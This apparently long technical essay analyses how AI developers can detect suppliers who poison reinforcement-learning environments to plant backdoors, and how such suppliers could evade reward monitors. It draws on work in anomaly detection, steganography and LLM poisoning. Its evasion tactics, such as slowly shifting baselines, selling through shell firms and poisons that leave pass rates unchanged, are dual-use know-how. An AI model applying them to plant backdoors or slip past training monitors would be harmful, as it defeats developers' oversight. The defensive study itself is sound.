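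A more basic difference is that in a water tank the deviation itself is the damage, while in training the damage is what the model learns. The poisoned verifier in the eight-attempt example left z at zero, so summing z over time would not reveal it. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in industrial plants, where an attacker who controls every sensor and every piece of equipment can keep the residuals at zero while driving the plant into an unsafe state. A supplier that writes both the tasks and the verifier has nearly that much control.

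For reward monitoring, undetected impact should therefore be measured as harm to the model, such as the highest backdoor success rate a supplier can reach at ten false alarms per run. We know that a cumulative sum limits deviations in reward much better than a stateless test, but no one has yet measured how much this limits poisoning.

### Moving what counts as normal

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed baseline. But many detectors keep updating theirs because what they monitor changes over time, and an attacker can influence those updates.

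The best-known demonstration involves internet backbone networks. Operators can use principal component analysis (PCA) to look for unusual floods of traffic. PCA finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in normal traffic, and a large amount of traffic that doesn't fit these patterns triggers an alarm. The operator recalculates the patterns every week from the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything the detector flagged.

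An attacker who plans to flood a network route can prepare by adding extra, fluctuating traffic to it in the weeks before. The detector learns that large swings on that route are normal. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, found that 5% more traffic each week for three weeks gave the later flood a 50% chance of going undetected, compared with about 4% without preparation. They called this a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog won't notice if its water heats up slowly.

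*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a fuller study by the same group, shows that poisoning a detector gradually helps the attacker. An attacker who did all the poisoning in one week needed about 18% extra traffic for the same 50% chance of evading detection. Increasing the extra traffic by 15% a week raised that chance above 70% after three weeks, but the detector rejected a relatively large part of the extra traffic in the first month. With slower growth, it rejected only about 5%. Each week the detector was trained on slightly poisoned data, so it accepted slightly more poison the next week.

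Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attacks on simulated traffic with no long-term trend, because their six months of real measurements changed too much for the detector to work consistently from one week to the next. They argue that steady traffic should be the easiest case for the detector, which makes its failure there more significant. When normal behaviour drifts, the detector can't easily distinguish the drift from poisoning. Reward curves have this problem, because pass rates are supposed to rise during training, and they differ from one model to the next.

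Slow attacks can do more damage than crude ones. Some file-sharing programs give every computer a position on an imaginary map, so that the distance between two computers predicts the delay between them. Each computer adjusts its position using other computers' reports, and a filter discards reports that differ too much from earlier ones. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues had malicious computers report positions that moved in steps too small for the filter to reject.

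They tested this on a real network of about 400 computers. Without an attack, the predicted delays had a median error of 11%. When 5% of the computers were malicious, the error rose to 28% after two hours and 57% after 14. An earlier attack, in which malicious computers reported random positions, never pushed the median error above 22%, even with more than 10% of the computers malicious and no filter. The slow attack did more damage even with a filter running that would have stopped the random one.

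### How far an attacker can move a baseline

Neither experiment gives a general limit on the attacker. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived such limits for a detector much like the simple reward detector. Their detector stores the average of n past data points as its centre and accepts a new point within a distance r of that centre. Every accepted point then helps determine the new centre.

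The attacker wants to move the centre in a chosen direction and can only add points. Its best strategy is to place each point just inside the accepted range, at a distance r from the current centre. If the baseline pass rate is 30% and the alarm triggers at deviations of more than 24 percentage points, this means adding an environment with a 54% pass rate. Let D be the total shift of the centre in radii, so that D = 1 means 24 percentage points.

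If the detector keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the one before. After i attack points, the shift is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the number of points an attacker needs:

i ≥ n (e^D − 1)

The effort grows exponentially with the shift. But a detector that never forgets also adapts more and more slowly to honest change, so many detectors use only a fixed number of points and drop an old one whenever a new one arrives. If the dropped point is an average one, each attack point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius however long the attack has lasted. Then D = i/n, and the attacker needs only i = nD points. For n = 1,000, the difference looks like this:

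| Shift of the centre | Points needed if the detector keeps all data | Points needed with a fixed window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 radius | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

Dropping a random point gives the same result on average. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point closest to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data, but the attacker's progress was still linear.

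These results assume that every new point comes from the attacker. Suppose instead that only a share ν does and the rest are honest. With a fixed window, an attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n, while an honest point pulls it back towards the original centre, on average by D/n. The expected change per point is therefore

(ν − (1 − ν) D) / n

This reaches zero when D = ν/(1 − ν), and the expected shift cannot exceed that value however long the attacker continues. The limit is about 0.05 radii when ν is 5%, 0.25 when it is 20%, and a full radius when it is 50%. If the detector raises an alarm at a deviation of 24 points, a supplier with a 5% share could move the baseline pass rate by up to 1.3 points, and one with a 20% share could move it by up to 6.

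The bound depends on three assumptions about honest points: they average out at the original centre, so there is no honest drift; they all lie within one radius of it; and the detector keeps accepting them after the centre has moved. It also assumes that the attacker knows the detector's exact state at every moment, which is more than a supplier would normally know. The bound applies to the average outcome, although the variation around it disappears for large windows and long attacks.

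The assumption that the detector keeps accepting honest points is the least realistic. Once the centre has moved far enough, the detector starts to reject some of them. They no longer pull the centre back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector that accepts only points inside its current range but monitors its own false alarms. If more than a share α of honest points trigger an alarm, it returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating. The expected shift then stays below

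(ν + α (1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

When the attacker's share is 20%, the limit is 0.256 for α = 0.5% and 0.316 for α = 5%, so a low false alarm rate keeps the limit close to the simpler bound of 0.25.

Kloft and Laskov checked the theory on requests to a real web server, with 20 kinds of attack. All the attacks lay at most 0.18 radii outside the accepted range, so a small shift was enough to hide them. The attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the data, depending on the attack. In a simulation of the attack predicted to need 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

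### Detectors that resist slow poisoning

A boiling frog attack will not eventually defeat every detector that keeps learning. In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, an attacker who controls a small share of the data makes no further progress after a certain point. The detector's designer can also limit how much any single data point affects the detector.

Rubinstein and colleagues did this with their defence, ANTIDOTE. Ordinary PCA looks for the directions in which the data has the highest variance. Because variance depends on squared distances, a few extreme points can dominate it. ANTIDOTE replaces it with the median absolute deviation,

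MAD = 1.486 × median of |value − median of all values|

where the factor 1.486 makes the result comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more extreme values than the normal one.

Suppose seven baseline environments have pass rates of 20, 25, 28, 30, 32, 35 and 40%, and a supplier then raises the last one from 40% to 90%.

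| Statistic | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 30 | 37.1 |
| Standard deviation | 6.1 | 22.0 |
| Alarm level, mean plus 3 standard deviations | 48 | 103 |
| Median | 30 | 30 |
| MAD | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Alarm level, median plus 3 MAD | 52 | 52 |

After the change, the ordinary detector could never flag a high pass rate, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. The change does not affect the robust detector.

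On the backbone data, ANTIDOTE and the ordinary detector performed similarly without poisoning. With 20% extra traffic added in one week, the ordinary detector was close to guessing at random. At 10%, it already performed significantly worse, but Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) describes ANTIDOTE as only slightly affected. Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE protected nearly all of the network's 144 routes and rejected more of the poisoned data. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) adds that ANTIDOTE raised significantly fewer false alarms under poisoning.

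A median can also be shifted by adding enough values on one side, even though it ignores how extreme those values are. If a supplier provides 20% of a baseline and all its environments have high pass rates, the median moves to the 62.5th percentile of the honest environments. With a spread of 8 points, this shifts it by about 2.5 points. A supplier that provides more than half of the baseline can put the median anywhere. A robust baseline therefore works best with a limit on each supplier's share.

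Another option is a rule that doesn't learn from the data. Later defences for the imaginary map of computers checked whether reported positions obeyed physical laws of motion, and withstood the frog-boiling attack in simulations and on a real network. Training rewards obey no such laws, so the nearest equivalents are simple facts about an environment. For example, an attempt that leaves the files unchanged shouldn't pass a bug-fixing task.

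### Baselines built from a supplier's own environments

A developer might compare new environments from a supplier with that supplier's earlier ones. The two sets share a style and a level of difficulty, so the spread should be small and the detector sensitive. But Kloft and Laskov's analysis offers the least protection here, because the supplier provides all the data.

A baseline might consist of a supplier's 40 most recent environments, with an average pass rate of 30% and a spread of 8 points. Each new environment replaces a typical old one. If every new environment is 8 points above the current average, a z-score of only 1, each raises the average by 8/40 = 0.2 points. After 120 deliveries, the average has risen by 24 points, so an environment at 54%, which would originally have been at the alarm threshold, is now average. A supplier with a long-term contract could deliver that many environments,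 and customers would probably mistake the rising pass rates for progress in their own models.

Widening the spread, as the attackers of the backbone networks did, may be even easier. If a supplier's environments are erratic enough to raise the standard deviation from 8 to 12 points, the alarm level rises from 54% to 66%. These environments don't have to contain poison, just more of the usual leaks and broken tests.

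Mixing in environments from other sources restores the bound, and capping each supplier's share tightens it. The cap can apply to the baseline alone, so a developer that buys half its environments from one company can still randomly pick just enough of them to make up 5% of the baseline. The drawback is a smaller baseline, or more work to find comparable environments elsewhere.

The cap has to apply to whoever controls the environments. Chan-Tin and colleagues point out that an attacker can often pose as many separate computers, and a supplier can similarly sell through several firms. If one supplier controls three apparently independent firms at 5% each, its combined share is 15%, which raises the limit from 1.3 points to 4.2. An intruder or a contractor who works for several suppliers would have the same advantage.

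Narrow baselines make it harder to keep any supplier's share small. If only eight environments resemble a new one closely enough and two of them come from the same supplier, that supplier's share is 25% and the limit on the shift is a third of a radius. With so few data points, the actual shift could be well above the average that the theorem describes.

Kloft and Laskov's other safeguard, stopping updates when false alarms increase, is hard to copy because rewards provide so little data. They suggest estimating the false alarm rate on newly collected data, such as a day's worth, before updating the detector. A web server receives enough requests for this. A developer that tests a new baseline on 40 trusted environments would expect 0.2 false alarms at a rate of 0.5% and 0.8 at a rate of 2%, so it would usually fail to notice that the rate had quadrupled.

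### Freezing the baseline

The simplest protection against a shifting baseline is to keep it fixed. A supplier that never contributed to the baseline then can't move it, however large its share of later deliveries.

A frozen baseline becomes outdated as the model improves. Suppose the developer recorded a baseline of 30% with last year's model, and the new model reaches 46% on the same honest environments at the same training step. Honest environments now have an average z-score of 2, and 16% of them exceed 3. With 500 environments, a single check produces about 79 false alarms instead of fewer than one. The frozen baseline can also hide poisoning. If a poisoned verifier rejects so many correct solutions that the new model stays at 30%, the environment appears exactly average.

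An outdated baseline affects cumulative sums most. If honest pass rates have risen by 4 points (half a standard deviation), an honest environment triggers a false alarm after about 38 checks on average instead of 940. The developer can raise the allowance k to compensate, but a supplier can then exploit the larger allowance.

A better approach is to freeze the choice of environments instead of their pass rates. The developer keeps a set of environments that it built itself or inspected thoroughly, and includes them in every training run. Their current pass rates are the baseline, so it follows the model's progress without using any supplier's data. The developer can also compare a moving baseline with this one. If the averages of 40 trusted and 40 purchased environments start out equal, chance differences between them have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A gap of 6 points would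 then be unlikely to occur by chance, and the patient supplier in the earlier example would reach it after 30 deliveries instead of 120.

Such a reference set becomes less useful as the model improves, because the model's progress on environments it has nearly mastered is a poor guide to how fast it should learn something new. The developer has to keep adding harder environments and inspect each one as carefully as the first. The developer's own environments may also differ in style from those on the market, which makes environments from honest suppliers look unusual and forces the developer to accept a wider spread. If the developer fills gaps in the set with purchased environments that it has only checked against the current baseline, suppliers can start moving the baseline again.

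## Spreading a poison thinly across many environments

To catch a supplier that shifts each of several hundred environments by a tiny amount, the developer needs a pooled test, a single statistical test on the combined data from many environments. Nobody seems to have published a study of pooled tests on training rewards, but researchers in steganography, the hiding of secret messages in ordinary files, have worked on a very similar problem with images since 2006.

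### Hiding a message across many images

*Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Ker, 2006) imagines a criminal who hides information in the photographs on a hard disk that the police then seize. The police have a detector that estimates how full of hidden data an image is. The detector is imprecise, so testing thousands of innocent photographs one at a time would produce many false alarms. Instead, the police combine the estimates for all N images and test only whether any image contains hidden data.

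The criminal decides what share r of the images to use and what proportion p of each one's capacity to fill. The size of the message fixes the product rp, so using fewer images means filling each of them more. Ker found that whether hiding a little in every image is safest depends on how the police combine their estimates.

| How the inspector combines the estimates | The sender's best response |
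| --- | --- |
| Count how many are above zero | Fill a few images completely |
| Average them | Spreading makes no difference |
| Likelihood ratio test | Use every image if the message is very small, otherwise fill a few completely |

Counting ignores the size of each estimate, so a full image counts no more than a slightly full one. The average depends only on the total amount of hidden data. The likelihood ratio test compares how well the estimates fit two explanations: that some images contain hidden data, or that none do. In the cases Ker calculated, the best response to this test switched directly from one extreme to the other.

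However the sender divides the message, evidence accumulates faster than random error. Suppose hidden data raises each estimate by s, and the estimates have random errors with standard deviation σ. Over N images the hidden data adds Ns to the total, while the errors partly cancel and have a standard deviation of only σ√N. The pooled z-score is therefore

z = Ns / (σ√N) = √N · s/σ

To keep z below a fixed limit, the sender has to reduce s in proportion to 1/√N. The total, Ns, can then grow only in proportion to √N. Under this square-root law, four times as many images allow only twice as much hidden data.

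Ker tested the theory on 14,000 photographs, simulating tens of millions of hiding attempts and inspections. Detection was just becoming possible, though still unreliable, for 10 images filled to 1% of their capacity, 100 images filled to 0.3%, and 1,000 images filled to 0.1%. The hidden data totalled 0.1, 0.3 and 1 times the capacity of a single image. A hundred times as many images therefore allowed about ten times as much hidden data, as the law predicts.

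Ker (2010) stressed in a later lecture, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, that the law applies only if hiding data changes the statistics of the images. A sender who could match the statistics of innocent images exactly could hide an amount proportional to N, but Ker doubted that anyone knows the exact statistics of real photographs. Matching is much easier against a reward detector, because it checks only a few summary statistics. The poisoned verifier in the eight-attempt example left the pass rate unchanged, so a pooled test on pass rates would not limit that supplier at all.

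### When spreading helps the sender

Some images are harder for a detector to inspect than others, and a sender can exploit this. In *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich studied senders who hide a fixed average amount of data per image. As the senders grouped more images together, detection first became harder and only later easier. On real photographs, the detector's performance fell by up to about 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and even groups of five images helped the sender considerably.

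Grouping images helps the sender because a group usually contains some that are hard to inspect, and the sender can hide most of the message in those. A sender who hides the same amount in every image gains nothing from grouping. If hard images are rare, small groups can be riskier than single images, as Dworetzky and Fridrich confirmed on collections built for the purpose.

If a sender has a copy of the inspector's detector, the amount of data they can safely hide can grow faster than the square root of the number of images, N. Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2024), in *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation*, found that it grew roughly as N to the power of 0.85 over tens of thousands of images. They attribute this to images that hardly affect the detector's output even when full of hidden data, since a larger collection contains more of them.

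But the sender usually has to guess which detector the inspector uses. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) gave the sender and inspector different detectors. The table shows results for a fairly cautious sender when the inspector uses a neural network called SRNet.

| Detector the sender uses to plan | Growth exponent | Safe data with four times as many images |
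| --- | --- | --- |
| SRNet, like the inspector | 0.79 | 3.0 times as much |
| One of two other neural networks | 0.64–0.66 | about 2.5 times |
| An older, weaker detector | 0.50 | 2.0 times |

A greedier sender, who completely filled the images that looked safest, did much worse with the weaker detector. This sender's exponent was between 0.13 and 0.40 against the three neural networks, so spreading the message evenly would have worked better.

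Dworetzky and Fridrich advise inspectors to keep their detectors secret and to use different ones from the sender's, though not necessarily better ones. Their results support this advice only for the greedy sender, so secrecy seems to help most against a sender who relies on a poor guess about the inspector's detector. When the inspector had the weaker detector, the cautious sender's exponent was no lower with a neural network (0.78–0.80) than with the inspector's own detector (0.77).

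### The same calculation for rewards

Suppose the honest pass rate of an environment is 50%, and the model makes 1,000 attempts there. The measured pass rate then has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points

A supplier that raises the pass rate by one percentage point in one environment produces z = 0.01 / 0.0158 = 0.6, which nobody would notice. If it does the same in 400 environments, the pooled z-score is √400 = 20 times as large, or 12.6, which would practically never occur by chance.

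Suppose the supplier wants to keep the expected pooled z below 2. With an alarm at z = 3, the supplier would then face at most a 16% risk of detection.

| Number of environments | Largest shift in each | Extra passes in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 points | 32 |
| 100 | 0.32 points | 316 |
| 400 | 0.16 points | 632 |
| 1,600 | 0.08 points | 1,265 |

With 400 environments, the supplier can change 632 results out of 400,000. Delivering four times as many environments only doubles the number of results it can change. If these conditions held in practice, spreading a poison thinly would be a poor strategy for any supplier whose poison has to change the pass rate.

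### When honest environments differ

The calculation assumes that the developer knows the honest pass rate of every environment and that only chance can move the measured one. Suppose instead that honest pass rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is plausible for a mixed collection, and the developer doesn't know the true value for any particular environment. The error for each is now √(15² + 1.6²) = 15.1 points instead of 1.6. The same one-point shift in 400 environments gives a pooled z of only

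√400 × 1 / 15.1 = 1.3

More attempts would hardly help. The developer would need about 36,000 environments to get back to 12.6. With the 8-point spread of the simple detector described earlier, z would be about 2.5, still below the alarm threshold.

Even this assumes that the developer knows the honest average exactly. If the developer estimates it from 40 trusted environments, the estimate has an error of about 2.4 points, which testing more of the supplier's environments doesn't reduce. With that error included, the pooled z for the one-point shift falls to 0.4. The next table gives the largest shift per environment that keeps the expected pooled z below 2.

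| Number of environments | Developer knows each honest pass rate | Developer knows only the average | Developer estimates the average from 40 trusted environments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.32 points | 3.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 400 | 0.16 points | 1.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,600 | 0.08 points | 0.75 points | 4.8 points |

In the last column, the limit per environment barely falls as the number of environments grows, so four times as many environments allow nearly four times the total shift. The developer loses the protection of the square-root law, and the best remedy would be a larger set of trusted environments.

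Ker ran into the same problem with images. For some kinds of photograph, the detector's estimates were too high by 0.005 or more on average. Even this small error caused many false alarms in the pooled tests, because a constant error looks exactly like a message spread evenly over every image. Similarly, if a supplier's honest environments are one point easier than the developer expects, a test that ignores such differences gives z = 12.6 when there is no poison.

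Ker suggested two remedies. The inspector can allow for the largest plausible error, but then a sender can hide data in every image while staying within that allowance. Or the inspector can look for a distinct cluster of unusual images, which catches a sender who hides data in only a few images but not one who uses them all.

The same problem arises in research on hidden radio transmissions. According to *Structural Limits of Soft Fusion in Multi-Warden Covert Communication* (2026), the square-root law for radio arises when the listener has accurate statistical knowledge of the background noise. If the listener is unsure of the noise level, the amount a sender can hide may grow in proportion to time. In *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, He, Yan and Zhou (2016) object that this result assumes the noise is always at the worst level for the listener, so a real sender can't rely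 on it. They recommend averaging over the possible noise levels, as the table above does for the honest average.

Uncertainty can also limit the sender. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) states that a sender who doesn't know a lower limit for the listener's noise can safely transmit even less than the square root allows. A supplier is in a similar position if it doesn't know how many trusted environments the developer has. It may have to plan for the strict first column of the table, even if the last column is the one that applies.

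A supplier that does know how honest environments vary can improve on an even shift, just as image senders do. Suppose the developer can predict the pass rate to within about 5 points in half of the 400 environments and 25 points in the other half. If the supplier shifts every environment by one point and the developer gives more weight to the predictable ones, the pooled z is 2.9. For the same average shift, the pooled z is lowest when each environment's shift is proportional to the square of the developer's prediction error. The supplier then shifts the predictable environments by 0.08 points and the unpredictable ones by 1.9, which lowers the pooled z to 1.1.

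### Which environments to pool, and in which direction

Adding up z-scores also works only if the shifts go the same way. If a supplier raised the pass rate by one point in 200 environments and lowered it by one point in the other 200, the sum would be zero. The developer can add up squared z-scores instead, since a square is positive either way. If the developer knows every honest pass rate, the total for the 400 environments is still 5.7 standard deviations above normal. But with a 15-point spread in pass rates between honest environments, the shifts increase the average squared deviation by only 0.4%, while chance alone changes it by about 7%.

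The developer also has to know which environments come from the same supplier. If the supplier sells its 400 environments through 20 companies, 20 at a time, the pooled z for each company is 2.8 instead of 12.6, just below an alarm at 3. Splitting the deliveries equally among k companies divides z by √k. Separate contracts with different teams at the same laboratory would have the same effect if nobody combines the records.

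Pooling the results from all outside suppliers avoids the problem of hidden ownership but dilutes the signal. If the 400 poisoned environments are among 2,000 purchased ones, the pooled z is 5.7 when the developer knows every environment's honest pass rate, and 0.6 when it knows only their average and the spread is 15 points. Hidden ownership therefore matters less when the developer has good baselines. With poor ones, it may miss a thinly spread poison even if it has a full list of ownership.

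### A few strong shifts or many faint ones

A supplier could instead put the whole shift into a few environments. The average would be the same, but a developer can also check whether too many environments have fairly high z-scores. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) developed a systematic way to do this, called *higher criticism*, from an idea of the statistician John Tukey.

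The developer first converts each z-score into a p-value, the chance that an honest environment would score at least as high. By definition, about 5% of honest environments have p-values below 0.05, and so on for any cut-off c. For each cut-off, the test calculates

(observed share below c − c) / √(c (1 − c) / N)

and it uses the largest result over a range of cut-offs. An honest collection gets many chances to produce a high value this way, so the alarm level has to be higher than for a single z-score.

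The table shows three ways to divide the same total shift among 400 environments. The developer is again assumed to know every honest pass rate. The single cut-off is z = 2, which about 9 honest environments would exceed by chance.

| Shifted environments | Shift in each | Pooled z of the average | Expected number above z = 2 | Excess in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.16 points | 2 | 11.5 | 0.8 |
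| 20 | 3.2 points | 2 | 18.6 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 7.9 points | 2 | 16.9 | 2.6 |

The average can't distinguish these cases. Counting high scores works better for the 20 moderately shifted environments, and nearly all of the 8 strongly shifted ones would trigger individual alarms at z = 3. Both methods miss only the faintest shift, for which the average is the better test. Higher criticism is most useful when the number of shifted environments is below roughly √N, which is 20 here.

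Donoho and Jin proved that, for large N, higher criticism detects shifts wherever the likelihood ratio test could, and it doesn't require knowing how many values have shifted or by how much. This suits a developer who doesn't know what the supplier is doing. If the developer also uses a pooled average and individual alarms, the supplier has no safe way to divide a shift that is large enough to be worth detecting.

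But that guarantee again depends on knowing what honest results look like. With a 15-point spread, 20 environments that each shift by 20 points have expected z-scores of only 1.3, and the excess above z = 2 is about 1.5 standard deviations. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that higher criticism assumes a known distribution of normal values, and develops tests for when that distribution is unknown. According to *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), such tests exist for unknown distributions that are symmetric. Honest pass rates may well be asymmetric, because leaked answers push them up much more often than down.

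### Doses that do not grow with the training set

A limit on the total shift protects the developer only if an effective poison needs a large shift. Experiments that vary the amount of poison suggest that a backdoor may not need one. The largest such study is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

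The experiment used 72 language models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words) at the standard ratio of tokens to parameters. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the backdoor was about equally strong and appeared at a similar stage of training.

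In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same training batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model has to learn from poisoned examples in a certain number of separate updates. If so, scattering poisoned tasks over a training run would not weaken a supplier's attack.

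The pattern also held for fine-tuning. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested poisoning meant to make a model reveal its training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the share of data that attackers could extract almost word for word stayed between 6% and 7.5% as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. *Backdoors in RLVR*, which used 200 poisoned tasks, extends the pattern to reinforcement learning.

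A constant dose does not always suffice, however. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and don't know whether more complex ones need more data. Their backdoors also faded slowly when training continued on clean text alone. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment on training with human preferences in which a backdoor meant to work for any harmful request failed if less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In their own experiments with number lists, one model learned a backdoor from about 500 poisoned examples, while another needed a few thousand.

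The attacker's goal matters too. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage to a model instead of a backdoor. They found that it follows a power law,

damage ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and the exponent a depends on the model and the stage of training. If a were 1, ten times as much clean data would reduce the damage tenfold. A supplier that wants to make a model worse overall therefore has to poison a substantial share of the data, and the square-root law could constrain it. A supplier that wants a backdoor may need only a fixed number of tasks.

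### Why a fixed dose can escape the square-root law

The square-root law and the constant dose concern different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. The law limits how far a supplier can shift the statistics in total, and this limit rises with the number of environments. A constant dose therefore becomes easier to hide with every environment the supplier adds. This may be the most important case for poisoning, although Dworetzky and Fridrich set it aside as uninteresting in their study of grouped images, because a sender with a fixed message can become as safe as it likes by using more images.

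If 200 poisoned tasks each get 40 attempts (five rounds of eight) and, as before, pass 40 percentage points more often than honest tasks, they produce 200 × 40 × 0.4 = 3,200 extra passes. With 25 tasks, and so 1,000 attempts, per environment, the supplier needs the following number of environments to keep the expected pooled z below 2.

| What the developer knows | Environments needed to hide 200 poisoned tasks |
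| --- | --- |
| Each honest pass rate | about 10,200 |
| Only the average, with a spread of 15 points | about 110 |
| An average estimated from 40 trusted environments | about 50 |

The pooled test would stop almost any real supplier from hiding this dose if the baselines were perfect, but with realistic baselines a supplier of moderate size could hide it. The assumed difference of 40 points also favors the developer. If the supplier chose poisoned tasks that pass about as often as honest ones, there would be no extra passes to detect. Attacks that don't alter the rewards, like the one in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, could also leave little for the test to detect.

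A poison can work without shifting the pass rate because learning depends on the covariance between a trait and success. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe how reinforcement learning changes a model's traits. Roughly, a trait spreads if the covariance is positive, meaning that attempts with the trait tend to score better, even if the reward doesn't target the trait. The paper's estimates closely matched how traits changed in models trained with GRPO.

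In the eight-attempt example, the covariance between the trait and the advantage is 0 when correctness is rewarded and 0.5 when the trait is. A developer who knew which trait to look for could pool these covariances over many environments, and the square-root law would apply to them. A developer who didn't know the trait would have to test thousands of candidates and accept more false alarms.

### Doses split across dissimilar environments

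It is not known whether a dose of poisoned tasks still works when a supplier splits it among very different kinds of environments. Suppose 200 poisoned tasks are enough in one set of maths problems. If the supplier instead puts five in each of 40 environments, covering maths, databases, web browsing and so on, the model might learn from all 200 combined, or it might learn nothing because five per environment is too few. If each of the 40 environments needed its own 200, the supplier would have to plant 8,000, and the pooled test would be much more likely to catch the poison.

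Some evidence suggests that models can combine such examples. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents began with extracts from many different texts and shared only the trigger and the gibberish. Clarke and colleagues trained an image classifier to misread the digits 0 to 4 when they carried a small white patch. It also misread 60% of patched images of other digits, which had never carried the patch in training. This figure was only 10% when the training data lacked enough clean images of 0 to 4.

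That condition could help or hinder a supplier. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean examples strengthened a backdoor most when they closely resembled the poisoned ones. In one case, mixing reward-hacking examples with similar clean tasks raised the rate of harmful answers from 7% to 16%. Mixing them with general instructions raised it to about 10%, and with maths word problems it was 6%. In the number-list experiment, replacing half of the similar clean examples with unrelated instructions reduced the backdoor's success rate from 34% to 28% or 10%, depending on who had written the responses to those instructions. Poison split across many environments would sit beside similar honest tasks in each one, but it would also be mixed with far more unrelated tasks from the others.

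The results also conflict on how thinly an attacker can spread a poison over time. Clarke and colleagues found that a backdoor weakened once training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on about one poisoned document per billion tokens, far fewer than one per batch, and still learned the backdoor. One possible reason is that their documents showed the unwanted behaviour openly, whereas Clarke and colleagues' number lists contained no visible trace of it.

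None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce the unwanted behaviour itself before a reward can strengthen it. If the model produces the behaviour often in one kind of environment and almost never in another, poisoned tasks of the second kind may not strengthen it at all. A direct test would train small open models on the same 200 poisoned tasks, first in one kind of environment, then divided among ten kinds and among forty, and measure the strength of the backdoor and the pooled z-score each time.

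## Detector designs that make evasion more costly

Cumulative sums, trusted reference environments, limits on each supplier's share of a baseline, and pooled tests all reduce the deviation that a supplier can hide. But they all rely on rewards produced by the supplier's verifier, so they can't detect a poison that leaves those rewards looking normal. Developers can also make the detector harder to predict, or collect evidence that the supplier can't influence. A design is useful if it forces the supplier to weaken its poison and is practical for the developer to run.

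### Randomized thresholds

A supplier that knows the alarm threshold can stay just below it. If the developer picks the threshold at random and keeps it secret, the supplier has to choose between a small deviation that is certain to go undetected and a larger one that might trigger the alarm.

Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, analysed this as a game between the operator of an industrial plant and an attacker who falsifies sensor readings. The attacker knows the plant, the detector and the list of possible thresholds, but not which threshold is in force. An attack that triggers an alarm earns nothing. The operator's best strategy is to choose the probabilities so that the attacker does equally well whichever threshold it aims for. If a low threshold allows a payoff of I₁ and a high one allows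 I₂, then

P(low) = 1 − I₁/I₂ and P(high) = I₁/I₂

Suppose the attacker's payoff is its z-score and the thresholds are 2 and 4. The formula then uses each threshold half the time. An attacker who stays just below 2 always gains 2, and one who stays just below 4 gains 4 half the time, which also averages 2. With normally distributed noise, the false alarm rate is 2.28%. A fixed threshold of 2.28 has the same false alarm rate, and an attacker who knew it would gain 2.28. Randomizing therefore reduces the attacker's gain by only 12%.

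| Thresholds and their probabilities | False alarm rate | Attacker's best expected gain | Gain with a fixed threshold at the same rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (1/2), 4 (1/2) | 2.28% | 2 | 2.28 |
| 2 (1/3), 3 (1/6), 4 (1/2) | 1.56% | 2 | 2.42 |
| 2.78 (1/2), 5.56 (1/2) | 0.27% | 2.78 | 3 |

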